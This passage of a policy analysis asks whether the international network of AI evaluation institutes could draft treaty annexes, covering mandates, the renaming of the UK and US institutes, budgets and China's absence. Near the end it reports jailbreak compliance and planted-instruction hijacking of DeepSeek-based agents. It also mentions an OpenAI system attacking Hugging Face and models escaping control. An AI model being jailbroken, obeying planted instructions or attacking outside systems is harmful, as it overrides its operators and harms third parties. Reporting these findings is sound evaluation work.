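| United Kingdom | UK AISI, in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Government decision, 2023 | Testing, research, advice to government | None stated |
| United States | US CAISI, in NIST, under the Department of Commerce | Executive decision | Voluntary testing agreements, research, guidance | **Represents US interests abroad** |

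Neither the EU AI Office's role nor US CAISI's amounts to authority to negotiate a treaty. The Commission lists support for international agreements on AI among the AI Office's tasks, but the Council still decides whether to open negotiations. In June 2025, the US Department of Commerce told US CAISI to represent American interests against burdensome foreign regulation. That task is partly diplomatic, but the government is unlikely to have chosen that wording if it wanted the institute to draft new international rules.

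Governments created most of the institutes without passing a law to establish them. The American institute's supporters saw this as a weakness. CSIS reports that in October 2024 companies including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI wrote to Congress asking it to authorise the institute by the end of the year, which it did not do. For a treaty, one advantage of having no such law is that a minister can give an institute a new task without waiting for parliament. The next minister can remove the task as easily, so a state that had spent two years negotiating with an institute would want more assurance that the institute's government stood behind it.

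### How the Council of Europe gave a committee a mandate

The Council of Europe's convention on AI is an example of governments creating a body to draft a treaty. The Council's foreign ministers, who meet as the Committee of Ministers, first had an ad hoc committee called CAHAI study whether a legal framework was feasible and what it might contain, from 2019 to 2021. The Council of Europe's *CAHAI Composition* (2022) counts 129 representatives. Seats went to the 47 member states, 26 internet companies, 17 human-rights, civil-society and academic organisations, and various observer states and international bodies.

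The ministers then created a different body, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), to write the text. Its terms of reference from the Council of Europe called for an "appropriate legal instrument" on AI and set a deadline of 15 November 2023. Governments were to send representatives "of the highest possible rank" in digital governance. According to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*, the terms also instructed the committee to "establish an international negotiation process". The network's founding texts contain no comparable instruction, legal instrument or deadline.

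The CAI first met in Rome on 4 April 2022 and elected Thomas Schneider of Switzerland as chair, according to Digital Watch's *Council of Europe’s Committee on AI holds inaugural meeting* (2022). Schneider, who headed international relations at the Swiss communications office, knew the subject but was an experienced international negotiator rather than a scientist who tested models. On 30 June the ministers made the committee's mandate more specific, telling it to draft a legally binding convention.

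Negotiations on the Council of Europe's AI treaty began in January 2023. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) lists the participants as the Council's 46 member states, the EU and eleven other countries, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia, with companies, academics and civil-society groups as observers. Seven of the network's ten members therefore took part, all but Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. Those seven governments had negotiators working on an AI treaty before most of the institutes existed.

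Much of the argument over the Council of Europe's AI convention was political. In July 2023, ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* objected to any blanket exemption for defence and national security and called for a broad definition of AI systems. The states eventually left national defence outside the convention and did not require parties to apply it to activities that protect their national security. They also let each party choose how to address the risks from private companies. Better measurements of AI systems would not have resolved any of these disputes, because the states disagreed about how far the convention should constrain them.

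The committee missed its deadline. On 18 December 2023 the Council of Europe (2023) published the draft as it stood after a second reading, noting that every provision was still open to "preliminary scrutiny reservations", which let a delegation consult its government on the wording before accepting it. The committee finished the text in March 2024. The Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* records that the Committee of Ministers adopted it on 17 May and opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September.

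The CAI took about 25 months from its first meeting to the convention's adoption, and the whole process took about five years from the start of CAHAI to the signing ceremony. The network has existed for two years and has produced one guidance document. The CAI's mandate explains at most part of this difference. It gave delegates a reason to settle on one text, which the institutes have lacked, but the CAI also had the staff of an established organisation and worked on a convention of general principles with no numerical thresholds. Even with its mandate, the committee could only draft the convention. Foreign ministers adopted it, and each government then decided whether to sign.

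The order in which the Council of Europe worked also bears on what the network could do. It kept the feasibility study, in which companies had seats, separate from the negotiation, in which they were observers. After finishing the convention, which contained the political commitments, the CAI wrote a detailed, non-binding method for assessing the risks and effects of AI systems, to help parties carry out the convention. The Council of Europe's *Former committees* describes both tasks as complete. The method did not have to pass through national parliaments.

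### Could governments simply grant the authority?

Governments have so far not given the institutes a mandate to negotiate, but they could. A foreign minister can issue full powers to a scientist as easily as to an ambassador. A government can also put an institute's director on its delegation to a conference, and the director can then adopt the text there without full powers. The CAI itself did not exist until ministers created it. Somebody would have to ask governments for permission before the network could draft a treaty, but the lack of permission so far does not rule it out.

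Supporters of a larger role can also point out that the US State Department co-hosted the San Francisco meeting. This is some evidence that American diplomats considered the network useful, but weak evidence that they saw it as a place to negotiate. The hosts described the meeting as technical, and the department's own rules require written authorisation for treaty negotiations, whoever hosts them. The State Department may have attended partly to keep the talks technical.

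Authorizing the network to negotiate would be difficult in practice because all ten members would have to grant their officials that authority, each through its own procedure. The grants would also have to be similar enough for the officials to negotiate on equal terms. If the British delegate could offer concessions while the American one could only discuss test methods, they would not really be negotiating. The EU's delegate would have directives from the Council, and the others would want to know what those directives allowed. The United States, which opposes global governance of AI, is unlikely to be among the first to grant such powers.

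If the ten governments wanted their institutes to negotiate, they could probably arrange it within a year. The State Department aims to complete its consultations with agencies in 30 days, and the Council took about three months to authorise the 2022 negotiation after the Commission's request. Most of the effort would go into first getting the governments to agree that they wanted a treaty, what it should cover and who else should take part. Once they had agreed, they could also have diplomats negotiate it.

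### What a grant would cost

A mandate to negotiate would change how the institutes work with one another, with companies and with the governments that use their results. No member institute has yet negotiated a treaty, so how large the drawbacks would be is a matter of judgement.

The first risk is that negotiating would make the institutes less candid with each other. In the 2024 pilot, the American and Singaporean teams shared their code and logs to find out why their maths scores differed. Scientists can do this easily when nothing depends on the score. If the two governments were negotiating a threshold based on that test, an American scientist who admitted a fault might weaken the American position, and could not offer a new position without clearance under the Circular 175 procedure. Teams would probably share less, and later, which would seriously harm a network whose best technical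 work came from open comparison.

Negotiators can limit the damage by sending experts into a separate room with an understanding that nothing said there commits anyone, or by circulating unofficial papers that no government has to defend. These arrangements work better when the experts are not also the negotiators. Large institutes such as UK AISI could assign different people to the two jobs, but a member with only a few specialists might have to use the same person for both.

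Access to companies' models is harder to protect. CSIS quoted Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, as saying in 2024 that all the leading developers had committed to work with it on testing. Those commitments were voluntary. Adan and colleagues warned that companies might be less willing to agree to testing if they knew that an institute would share the results with other institutes. A company would have more reason to be cautious if the institute testing its unreleased model were also negotiating the score at which the company must stop training.

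This worry applies less to the EU's AI Office, which depends less on developers' goodwill because it has legal powers to demand information from them and evaluate their models. Companies might also keep cooperating because they would rather have well-informed people set the thresholds. CSIS compares the institutes to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests and rates cars. That agency also represents the United States in international talks on vehicle regulations, apparently without losing the ability to test cars. But it can buy a new car from a dealer, whereas an institute that wants to test an unreleased AI model has to get it from the developer. Unless more governments pass laws that guarantee access, the risk of losing it is probably the most serious drawback of turning the institutes into negotiators.

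Negotiating would also make it harder for the institutes to appear neutral. In the pilot's reading test, the model's score rose as the evaluators put more effort into elicitation. A government that wanted to keep a domestic company's model below a threshold could therefore have its institute make less effort, without falsifying anything. Other institutes could expose this by repeating the test, but only if they had access to the model, and suspicion alone could spoil a negotiation. The institutes are not wholly neutral now, since US CAISI is instructed to defend American interests. But other governments would have much more reason to doubt a measurement if the official who made it also bargained over the consequences.

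Governments can avoid most of these difficulties by leaving the negotiation to diplomats and asking the institutes for technical text. Domestic rules already allow this. British lawyers defer to the expert department on technical substance, and the Commerce Department's order exempts staff who support another agency's negotiation. The rules also make some technical texts easier to approve than a treaty, depending on when governments adopt them. In the United States, an annex signed with a treaty goes through the same approval as the treaty, but under the Code of Federal Regulations, a later document that only supplies technical content for an existing agreement is not normally a new international agreement. In the EU, the Council can let its negotiator approve later changes if the agreement provides a simplified procedure for them. If a future AI treaty set out its main obligations clearly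 and included such a procedure, the institutes could help revise its test methods without a new mandate from ministers each time.

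## What do the turn to security and uncertain budgets mean for the network?

Ministers decide what most of the institutes may do, so changes in their priorities change what the network can offer treaty negotiators. Between February 2025 and the autumn of 2026, the British government renamed its institute once and the American government renamed its own twice. The members also removed "safety" from the network's name. Congress has funded the American institute one year at a time, at about an eighth of what Britain spends on its institute.

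### What each body dropped, kept and added

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute was becoming the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told the chair of the House of Commons science committee that other programmes in his department were dealing with bias.

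Most of the institute's existing work survived. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start, and Kyle promised that its work would not change. Kyle also kept one concern that people usually class as safety, which is that models could cause harm even when nobody misuses them. In his letter, he cited the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for this possibility. UK AISI can therefore still study whether a model might escape its developers' control.

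Kyle mainly added closer work with police and defence bodies. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The government also announced work with the defence ministry's science laboratory, although Kyle's letter suggests that this had already begun. He told the institute to take a leading role in testing both open and closed models, wherever they came from. On the same day, a different government unit announced a partnership with the American developer Anthropic to promote economic growth. UK AISI was not a party to the deal, but it evaluates Anthropic's models, so a foreign government might wonder how freely Britain would report a bad result.

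The American government changed more. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the U.S. AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the institute would stay in NIST and continue to make voluntary agreements with developers, write guidance and test for dangerous capabilities. Its tests would cover "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Unlike Kyle, Lutnick did not mention the risk of losing control of a model.

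Several of US CAISI's new duties concern international competition. It assesses rival countries' AI systems, how widely people adopt foreign AI, and who is ahead. It also looks for backdoors (hidden means of access) in adversaries' systems. Abroad, it represents American interests "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and it helps secure US dominance of international AI standards. Lutnick said standards would no longer limit innovators, and in the next sentence promised AI systems would meet national security standards. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece published the next day, called this language "somewhat contradictory".

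The duties themselves matter more for a treaty than the contradiction does. US CAISI has good reason to help write an international test for hacking ability, particularly one based on American methods. But if foreign governments used that test to restrict American models, CAISI's instructions would require it to object.

In late September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", and US CAISI changed its name again. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six duties almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The order could still complicate negotiations, because treaties have to define their subject. According to TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'*, Super Intelligence currently has the same definition as AI in federal law, but officials had 60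 days to develop a possible new one. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* quotes an instruction not to "acknowledge" the older term in any applicable setting. If that includes international talks, American delegates might have to object to the title of an AI treaty.

The network's own renaming in December 2025 was milder. In its press release on the change, the UK government used "safety" only in the old name and never used the word "risk". It argued that better measurement would increase public trust and so help people adopt AI. It still included joint work on testing, but left out two aims from the members' 2024 mission statement, research on risks and the sharing of tools with countries at all levels of development. But a press release is weak evidence that the members abandoned either aim. Canada's later paper on reporting results, for instance,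 discusses how to protect test questions about chemical and biological weapons.

NIST also runs a consortium of companies, universities and other organisations that contributes to its work on measurement. On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed it from the AI Safety Institute Consortium to the NIST AI Consortium. NIST kept measurement on the consortium's agenda, restarted a group on chemical and biological security, and added innovation, adoption and the promotion of American AI technology. One of the consortium's six groups still has "bias" in its name. It works with IARPA, a research agency for the intelligence services, and studies misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and faulty reasoning so that analysts can rely on language models.

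The consortium has little to show so far. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* notes that NIST had not published records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments. In its July 2026 *AI Consortium FAQs*, NIST said it expected activity to resume "in earnest" that August. Still, one of the consortium's groups will do work quite close to writing treaty annexes. It will produce "zero drafts", preliminary versions of testing standards, which NIST will pass to private standards bodies. Foreign organisations may apply to join. But NIST limits members' public statements about the consortium to a fixed paragraph and requires them to clear opinion articles with the agency. Experts drafting treaty text would need to report to their governments much more freely.

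### The American position on global rules

The United States had rejected global AI governance well before its speeches at the UN in September 2026. In India that February, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office, said his government totally rejected it. He argued that bureaucracy and centralised control would hold back adoption, according to Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. In June, Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, made a similar case at a Washington summit for countries cooperating on technology supply chains. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that he presented a declaration urging governments to treat AI mainly as an opportunity rather than something to restrict.

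Trump made the argument at the UN General Assembly on 22 September, rejecting any "globalist scheme of control". Kratsios repeated the phrase at the Security Council the next day. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* quotes him as saying that a global regulator would not secure a prosperous future. According to News' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026), he also warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance" and saw no reason to pause development. He thought each country should regulate for its own people.

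Kratsios cited the government's work with leading developers to test new models as evidence that the United States was already managing the risks. He also supported international dialogue, and the American government agreed that month to set up a hotline with China for serious AI incidents. But Trump ruled out closer cooperation with Beijing, explaining in remarks quoted by the Irish Times that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

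US policy therefore leaves some room for the network's present work. Americans can compare test methods with British or Japanese colleagues without accepting a global regulator. But a request to turn those methods into a treaty annex would come very close to the drift Kratsios described, because it would use a technical discussion to build international rules. The Finnish and Norwegian declaration shows how close technical work can come to international rule-making. Its signatories want countries to explore an international institution that could set standards, help with verification (checking whether parties keep an agreement) and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. The Irish Times said this sounded like the scheme Trump opposed.

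American policy may change. The president's new Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to recommend how the federal government should respond to advanced AI, including on biosecurity, cybersecurity, standards and the reporting of breaches. Stronger domestic rules could set American thresholds that a later administration might offer to other countries, but they could also strengthen the argument that every country should regulate for itself. Trump's term runs until January 2029, so it would be unwise to plan a treaty that depends on him changing his mind.

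### Does a focus on security help a treaty?

Supporters of a treaty have some reason to welcome the security agenda. States are more likely to accept international limits on AI help with biological weapons than on biased hiring software, because an epidemic can cross borders and most governments already oppose such weapons. Experts would also agree more easily on what counts as harm than they could for the copyright prompt in the multilingual exercise.

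The narrower agenda also matches much of what negotiators would need to measure. Britain and the United States both kept cyber, chemical and biological risks on the agenda when they renamed their institutes. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie presented the American change as a continuation of the institute's core mission. Later events give this view some support, since they suggest that the institute has not given up testing. In June 2026, CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* reported new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI under which US CAISI can test models before and after release.

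A modest name may also help keep the United States involved. An administration that dropped "safety" from its own institute's name would find it awkward to stay in an International Network of AI Safety Institutes. "Measurement, Evaluation and Science" doesn't commit it to anything it dislikes. This explanation is plausible, but the members instead cited their long-term priorities and the speed of AI development.

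The first objection to the security turn is that it could reduce support for work on other harms from AI, such as privacy violations, discrimination and faulty products. Several prompts in the multilingual exercise dealt with harms like these. If the two institutes with the most influence over the network's methods lose interest in them, smaller members may struggle to continue the work. This loss is tolerable for an AI treaty, because the Council of Europe's convention already covers human rights and a treaty with fewer subjects is usually easier to finish.

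Secrecy is a bigger problem, because bodies responsible for national security have good reasons to hide what they can detect, and governments can't easily base a treaty on results they aren't allowed to see. US CAISI leads "unclassified" evaluations, which ought to be easier to share, but the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, now leads the Super Intelligence Force. In Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research organisation, argues that such appointments make model safety a matter of executive discretion and secrecy.

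The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* interpreted UK AISI's work with the defence laboratory as a turn towards the use of AI by the military and security services. If that were so, other countries might suspect UK AISI of studying dangerous abilities in order to exploit them. Kyle's letter describes the work's purpose as assessing what advanced AI can do in fields of science with both civilian and military uses. Even a false suspicion could damage a negotiation, because governments outside the partnership cannot inspect the work.

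American opposition to binding rules is the most serious objection, and better tests would not remove that opposition. The United States can help write good methods for measuring biological risk and still refuse any obligation that depends on the results. The turn to security has probably made the network's technical work more relevant to a treaty without making the United States, its strongest member, more willing to join one.

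A modest new name can keep American experts in a forum that produces voluntary guidance, but it would not hide the purpose of a treaty annex if governments asked the network to write one. The American institute might then have to withdraw or try to weaken the text. The other members could continue without it, since the network has no known rule against it, but they would lose the institute that deals most closely with American AI developers, including several of the world's most important companies.

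### What American participation shows so far

What the United States does in the network is better evidence than the names it chooses. It helped lead the early work but missed the exercise on AI agents that the other members published in July 2025. Lutnick had announced the new mission only a few weeks earlier, so staff may have been busy with the reorganisation, or the government may have told them to stay away. The members have published no joint testing exercise since then, so nobody can check whether the absence was temporary.

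American involvement has been clearer in the documents the network has written, from the San Diego consensus to the July 2026 guidance, which complements a NIST draft. NIST's news list also mentions joint work by UK AISI and US CAISI, apparently from the middle of 2026. These suggest that CAISI still wants to influence how others test AI. Joint work with Britain alone is weaker evidence of commitment to the network, because the United States could get much of what it wants from one capable partner and ignore the other eight members.

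Outsiders could therefore learn a lot from the next joint exercise, especially if it covered chemical or biological weapons. None of the first three did, although both leading institutes name these weapons as a priority. If American staff ran the tests, shared their logs with all the members and agreed on how to report the results, the security agenda would have produced something negotiators could use. If Britain and the United States did this work privately and gave the other members only a summary, the network would have much less to offer.

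According to the Associated Press, US CAISI has stopped publishing its research, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why its reports on the safety of particular AI systems had ceased. NIST has since announced guidance, under the institute's newest name, on preparing for incidents during the training and testing of AI systems. Such general guidance is useful, but it doesn't let other governments check what the Americans found in a particular model.

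If a member proposed that the network write down thresholds, the American response would be a further test of Washington's position. The members could start modestly by describing which results on a hacking test should prompt closer study, without suggesting any legal duty. American agreement would show that Washington separates technical thresholds from global governance, while a refusal would show that it objects to an annex's content as well as its legal force. Nothing in the members' published guidance has yet required Washington to decide.

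### Budgets, staff and legal status

Congress gave US CAISI $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Associated Press puts that at about one-eighth of UK AISI's annual budget, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million. The country with most of the leading AI developers therefore spends far less on its institute than Britain does. These figures exclude testing by other American agencies, some of it secret, so total US spending on AI evaluation is higher.

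The American institute has problems besides money. The government hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed them within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, the institute's parent agency, has since done both jobs. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government recently asked staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that politicians could alter or suppress findings to please technology companies. Others think the connection could bring the institute more attention and money.

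An institute close to the president would have a better idea of what the United States might accept in a treaty. But other governments would find its measurements harder to trust, because the White House would have an interest in the results.

Kratsios opposes global governance, but he told a House committee in July 2026 that US CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources". He said the government struggles to hire people who can test AI models because they can easily earn more at private companies. His solution was to recruit them for limited "tours of duty". That might work well for testing, where recent industry experience is valuable. It would work less well for writing an annex over several years, since the person who agreed to a definition in the first year could be back at a company when other countries reopened it in the third.

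Congress may give the institute a firmer basis. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee approved a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte to write US CAISI into law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. The vote was unanimous, according to FedScoop, and the bill would provide $20 million a year. Obernolte thinks the institute will eventually need closer to $100 million. He proposed that figure in an amendment but withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say exactly what the work would cost. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported it.

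A month later OpenAI disclosed that one of its systems had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and Obernolte used the case to argue that the institute's work was urgent. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support. With Democrats, Republicans, the White House science adviser and a leading developer all in favour, $20 million looks politically possible. But committee approval is an early step. Both chambers must pass the bill before the present Congress ends in January 2027, or its sponsors must start again. Even if it becomes law, the bill only authorises the $20 million, and Congress must still appropriate the money, normally each year.

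Congress often passes its yearly funding bills late. Lawmakers released the 2026 bill for the Commerce Department and the science agencies only weeks before temporary funding was due to expire on 30 January 2026, nearly four months into the fiscal year. But the bill showed that Congress can protect technical agencies from cuts the president wants. FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies* reports that negotiators from both parties mostly ignored the administration's proposed deep cuts.

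The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five of its funding bills for fiscal year 2027 on 12 November 2026, six weeks after that fiscal year began. Its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $81 billion for the departments and agencies in that bill. US CAISI's $10 million is roughly one eight-thousandth of that. Congress could easily afford to give the institute ten times as much, so the shortage reflects how little priority it has given the institute until now.

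Britain's institute has more money, but no dedicated law protects it. In July 2026 the prime minister broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed UK AISI since 2023, and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates the government. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* also makes the Cabinet Office responsible for overall AI strategy and the civil service's use of AI. If Britain negotiated an AI treaty, the Cabinet Office would now be the obvious department to provide the expertise.

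The move could raise UK AISI's standing, because it is now closer to the people who decide what Britain will sign. The institute describes its purpose as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", and that purpose survived the change of department. But the reorganisation also shows how quickly a prime minister can rearrange the bodies the network relies on. Another prime minister could separate the institute from AI strategy again or merge it with a security agency.

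Canada set aside C$50 million over five years in its 2024 federal budget to create its institute. The South Korean institute and the EU's AI Office have a basis in legislation, which makes them harder to abolish than the other members' institutes, though a law does not guarantee enough staff or computing power.

### Who pays for coordination?

The network has announced no common budget. Members appear to pay for their own staff and travel, while the member leading a project contributes the extra work. Britain has coordinated the other members since December 2025, presumably with money from UK AISI's budget. Some support is in kind, such as the computing and technical work Singapore provided for Kenya's test tasks.

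Coordination is probably cheap. If it took ten full-time people, each costing $200,000 a year including travel and office space, the total would be $2 million a year. That is about 2.5% of UK AISI's estimated budget but a fifth of US CAISI's. These figures are only illustrative, but if they are roughly right, Britain is probably a more practical coordinator than the United States, even leaving politics aside, and a few members could probably afford a small permanent secretariat if they wanted one.

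The network depends on Britain for coordination, testing and software, a weakness that more British money would not fix. If a future British government cut UK AISI's budget or told it to concentrate on domestic security, the network would lose both its organiser and some of its best technical work. Parties to a treaty usually share the cost of its secretariat so that no single government can close it. The network's members would have to agree on something similar before negotiators could safely depend on the network for an annex.

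### Funding periods and negotiating time

A negotiation lasts longer than most of the institutes' budgets. The table compares the two known funding periods with how long earlier and current talks have taken.

| Funding or negotiation | Approximate length |
|---|---|
| One yearly appropriation for US CAISI | 12 months |
| Canada's first funding for its institute | 5 years |
| UN climate convention, from mandate to adopted text | 17 months |
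| UN climate convention, from mandate to entry into force | 3 years and 3 months |
| Council of Europe AI convention, from the drafting committee's first meeting to adoption | 25 months |
| Council of Europe AI convention, from the start of the feasibility study to signature | 5 years |
| Talks on autonomous weapons, from 2014 to the 2028 target for a possible accord | 14 years |

If a negotiation took 25 months, as the Council of Europe's did, it would span at least two new American appropriations. This alone should not stop US CAISI from taking part, since American diplomats also depend on yearly budgets and negotiate for much longer than a year. But a large foreign ministry can replace people and move money between subjects. An institute with $10 million and no permanent director has little to spare if Congress delays its funds or two specialists leave.

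Experts might not need to work throughout the talks. Negotiators might ask them for a first draft of the annex in six months and then return with questions. This would suit a short funding period, as long as somebody kept the records and could explain the earlier choices. The members' voluntary guidance took seven months after the San Diego meeting, so a first draft within one budget year is conceivable. A draft that set thresholds and had to satisfy governments would probably take longer.

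The harder problem is keeping an AI annex current after the treaty is adopted. The annex would need new tests whenever developers found better ways to use their models or old test questions leaked into training data, and this work would last as long as the treaty, perhaps for decades. Canada's five-year grant could cover drafting an annex and revising it once or twice, but a single American appropriation might not cover even the first draft. States that wanted the institutes to maintain the annex would therefore need to promise the money when they adopted the treaty, while governments still need each other's signatures and such promises are easier to get.

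## Can a network without China draft rules that China would accept?

Even a well-funded annex would achieve little without the countries that build the most advanced models. China is one of them, and it is not in the network. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion article by a technology policy adviser, calls China the only country besides the United States with genuine frontier capability. Chinese developers also release open-weight models, which people in Asia, Africa and Latin America already use in their own applications. A treaty without China would not limit those models.

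### How China came to be outside

China attended the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, although its officials were invited to only some of the meetings, according to Adan and colleagues. It did not sign the Seoul statement six months later. Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* (2024) called China "notable by its absence" from the list of members, but gave no reason.

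No public record shows that China asked to join, or that the members invited it or turned it down. Adan and colleagues, writing just before the first meeting, thought the United States and its allies might be reluctant to include the Chinese government, because Washington had raised concerns about how China might misuse AI. They also noted that Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, had hinted that she might invite Chinese scientists to San Francisco. Inviting scientists would have given Beijing no say in the network's decisions. *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?*, published by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, says China's part in the meetings and joint tests was uncertain while the network was taking shape.

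American reluctance is the most likely reason that China is not a member, but there is little evidence for this. China may never have asked to join, and the members have not admitted anyone since the launch. India is not a member either, although it now has its own AI safety institute.

### China's own institutions

In February 2025, on the sidelines of the AI summit in Paris, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). DigiChina found it described on the official list of side events as "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute". On its website, the association claimed to represent China in dealings with similar institutes abroad. The site was only in English at first, so the founders were presumably addressing foreigners.

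IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* calls CnAISDA China's official counterpart to the AI safety institutes. CnAISDA is a group of institutions that includes Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT, a think tank inside the industry ministry. Its Chinese name translates more closely as "research network" and puts development before safety. The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, so Britain's change from "Safety" to "Security" would be hard to express in Chinese. Treaty drafters working in both languages would have to define the word rather than rely on its ordinary meaning.

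The association is not known for running tests under its own name, but its members do work similar to that of the network's institutes. According to Adan and colleagues, CAICT evaluates models on a platform called Fangsheng. The Shanghai AI Lab developed OpenCompass, a widely used evaluation platform, and SALAD-Bench, a benchmark that tests, among other things, whether models help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. China therefore has experts who could check the network's measurements.

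It is less clear whether those experts could speak for their government. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) expected the association to face substantial challenges at home and growing geopolitical tension. Later that year, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* still described obstacles to turning the association's ambition into influence. But most of the network's own institutes have no authority to negotiate, so this uncertainty is a poor reason to refuse technical work with CnAISDA.

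In July 2025 China's Premier Li Qiang also proposed a much larger body, a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly with its headquarters in Shanghai. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a newsletter article, predicted that the organization would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance and represent China and its allies at the UN.

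That was one newsletter's forecast, and the organisation's current status is uncertain. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), Asia Society's account of that July's AI conference in Shanghai, includes it among its topics. The Indian Express article, written after the UN meetings in September 2026, still treats it as a proposal, though many developing countries find it attractive. If the organisation opened with its own technical staff, China would have somewhere else to develop test methods and less reason to accept the network's.

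### What Beijing says it wants

China prefers to make AI rules through the UN. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council in September 2026 that the UN had an important role in balancing AI's potential with its dangers. The Irish Times' *A global scheme for AI* reports that he wanted countries to coordinate technical standards and agree on a global governance framework "at an early date".

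Fu also attacked the practice of forming "exclusive small circles" in technology and forcing countries to choose sides. His target was Pax Silica, the American project to make supply chains for chips and AI less dependent on China. The network, unlike Pax Silica, doesn't ask anyone to stop buying Chinese products, but a Chinese diplomat could easily make the same complaint about a treaty text from ten members, most of them American allies.

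China already regulates AI quite tightly at home. The Indian Express lists algorithm registries, rules for generative AI and compulsory labels on synthetic content. According to the Irish Times, Beijing does not oppose international oversight within the UN. China did not sign the Finnish and Norwegian declaration in favour of binding oversight, but neither did the United States or India. China would probably object to who wrote the network's text at least as much as to what the text required.

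This preference for the UN is partly self-interested. China is a permanent member of the Security Council and has many supporters in the General Assembly, whereas it would join the network as a latecomer. China has also supported a global framework only in general terms, as in Fu's speech. It would find it much harder to let foreign inspectors check whether a Chinese company had exceeded a capability threshold.

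### How China's absence would weaken a draft

China has not taken part in any of the tests on which the network might base a threshold. Singapore, Australia and Canada translated prompts into Mandarin and Cantonese without involving a Chinese institute. In the 2024 pilot, the American and Singaporean teams needed each other's logs to explain why their maths scores differed. Chinese experts who received a finished threshold would have no such logs, so they could not easily tell whether a score reflected a model's ability or the testers' software settings.

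The members could publish more, but Adan and colleagues think institutes might not want to share techniques that bring out a model's abilities, in case rivals use them to build more powerful systems. In the pilot's reading test, the score depended heavily on those techniques. China would therefore need some of the information that the members have most reason to withhold. An annex could specify a simpler method that everyone is willing to share, but that method might underestimate what a determined user could get a model to do.

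Access to computing power could also become a problem. According to Asia Society, Chinese groups have limited access to the best chips for uses that include safety evaluation. A test that needed a very large amount of computing power would be easier for American institutes to run than for Chinese ones. Beijing might reasonably object to a measurement that American export controls made difficult to repeat.

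China might object to even a technically sound draft if others had written it. If the members settled the definitions and test methods before China joined, Chinese delegates could only accept them or try to reopen them. They might reopen a good definition just to show that they had influenced the text. Chinese officials would find it easier to defend the result at home if Chinese scientists had helped write it, though early participation would not guarantee agreement.

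### When evaluation serves competition

US CAISI's tests of Chinese models would make Beijing more suspicious. On 30 September 2025 the institute published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It found that DeepSeek's best model was behind the best American ones in almost every area, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity.

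The security results were more striking. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. These findings are useful, and testers in other countries can check them because DeepSeek's models are open-weight.

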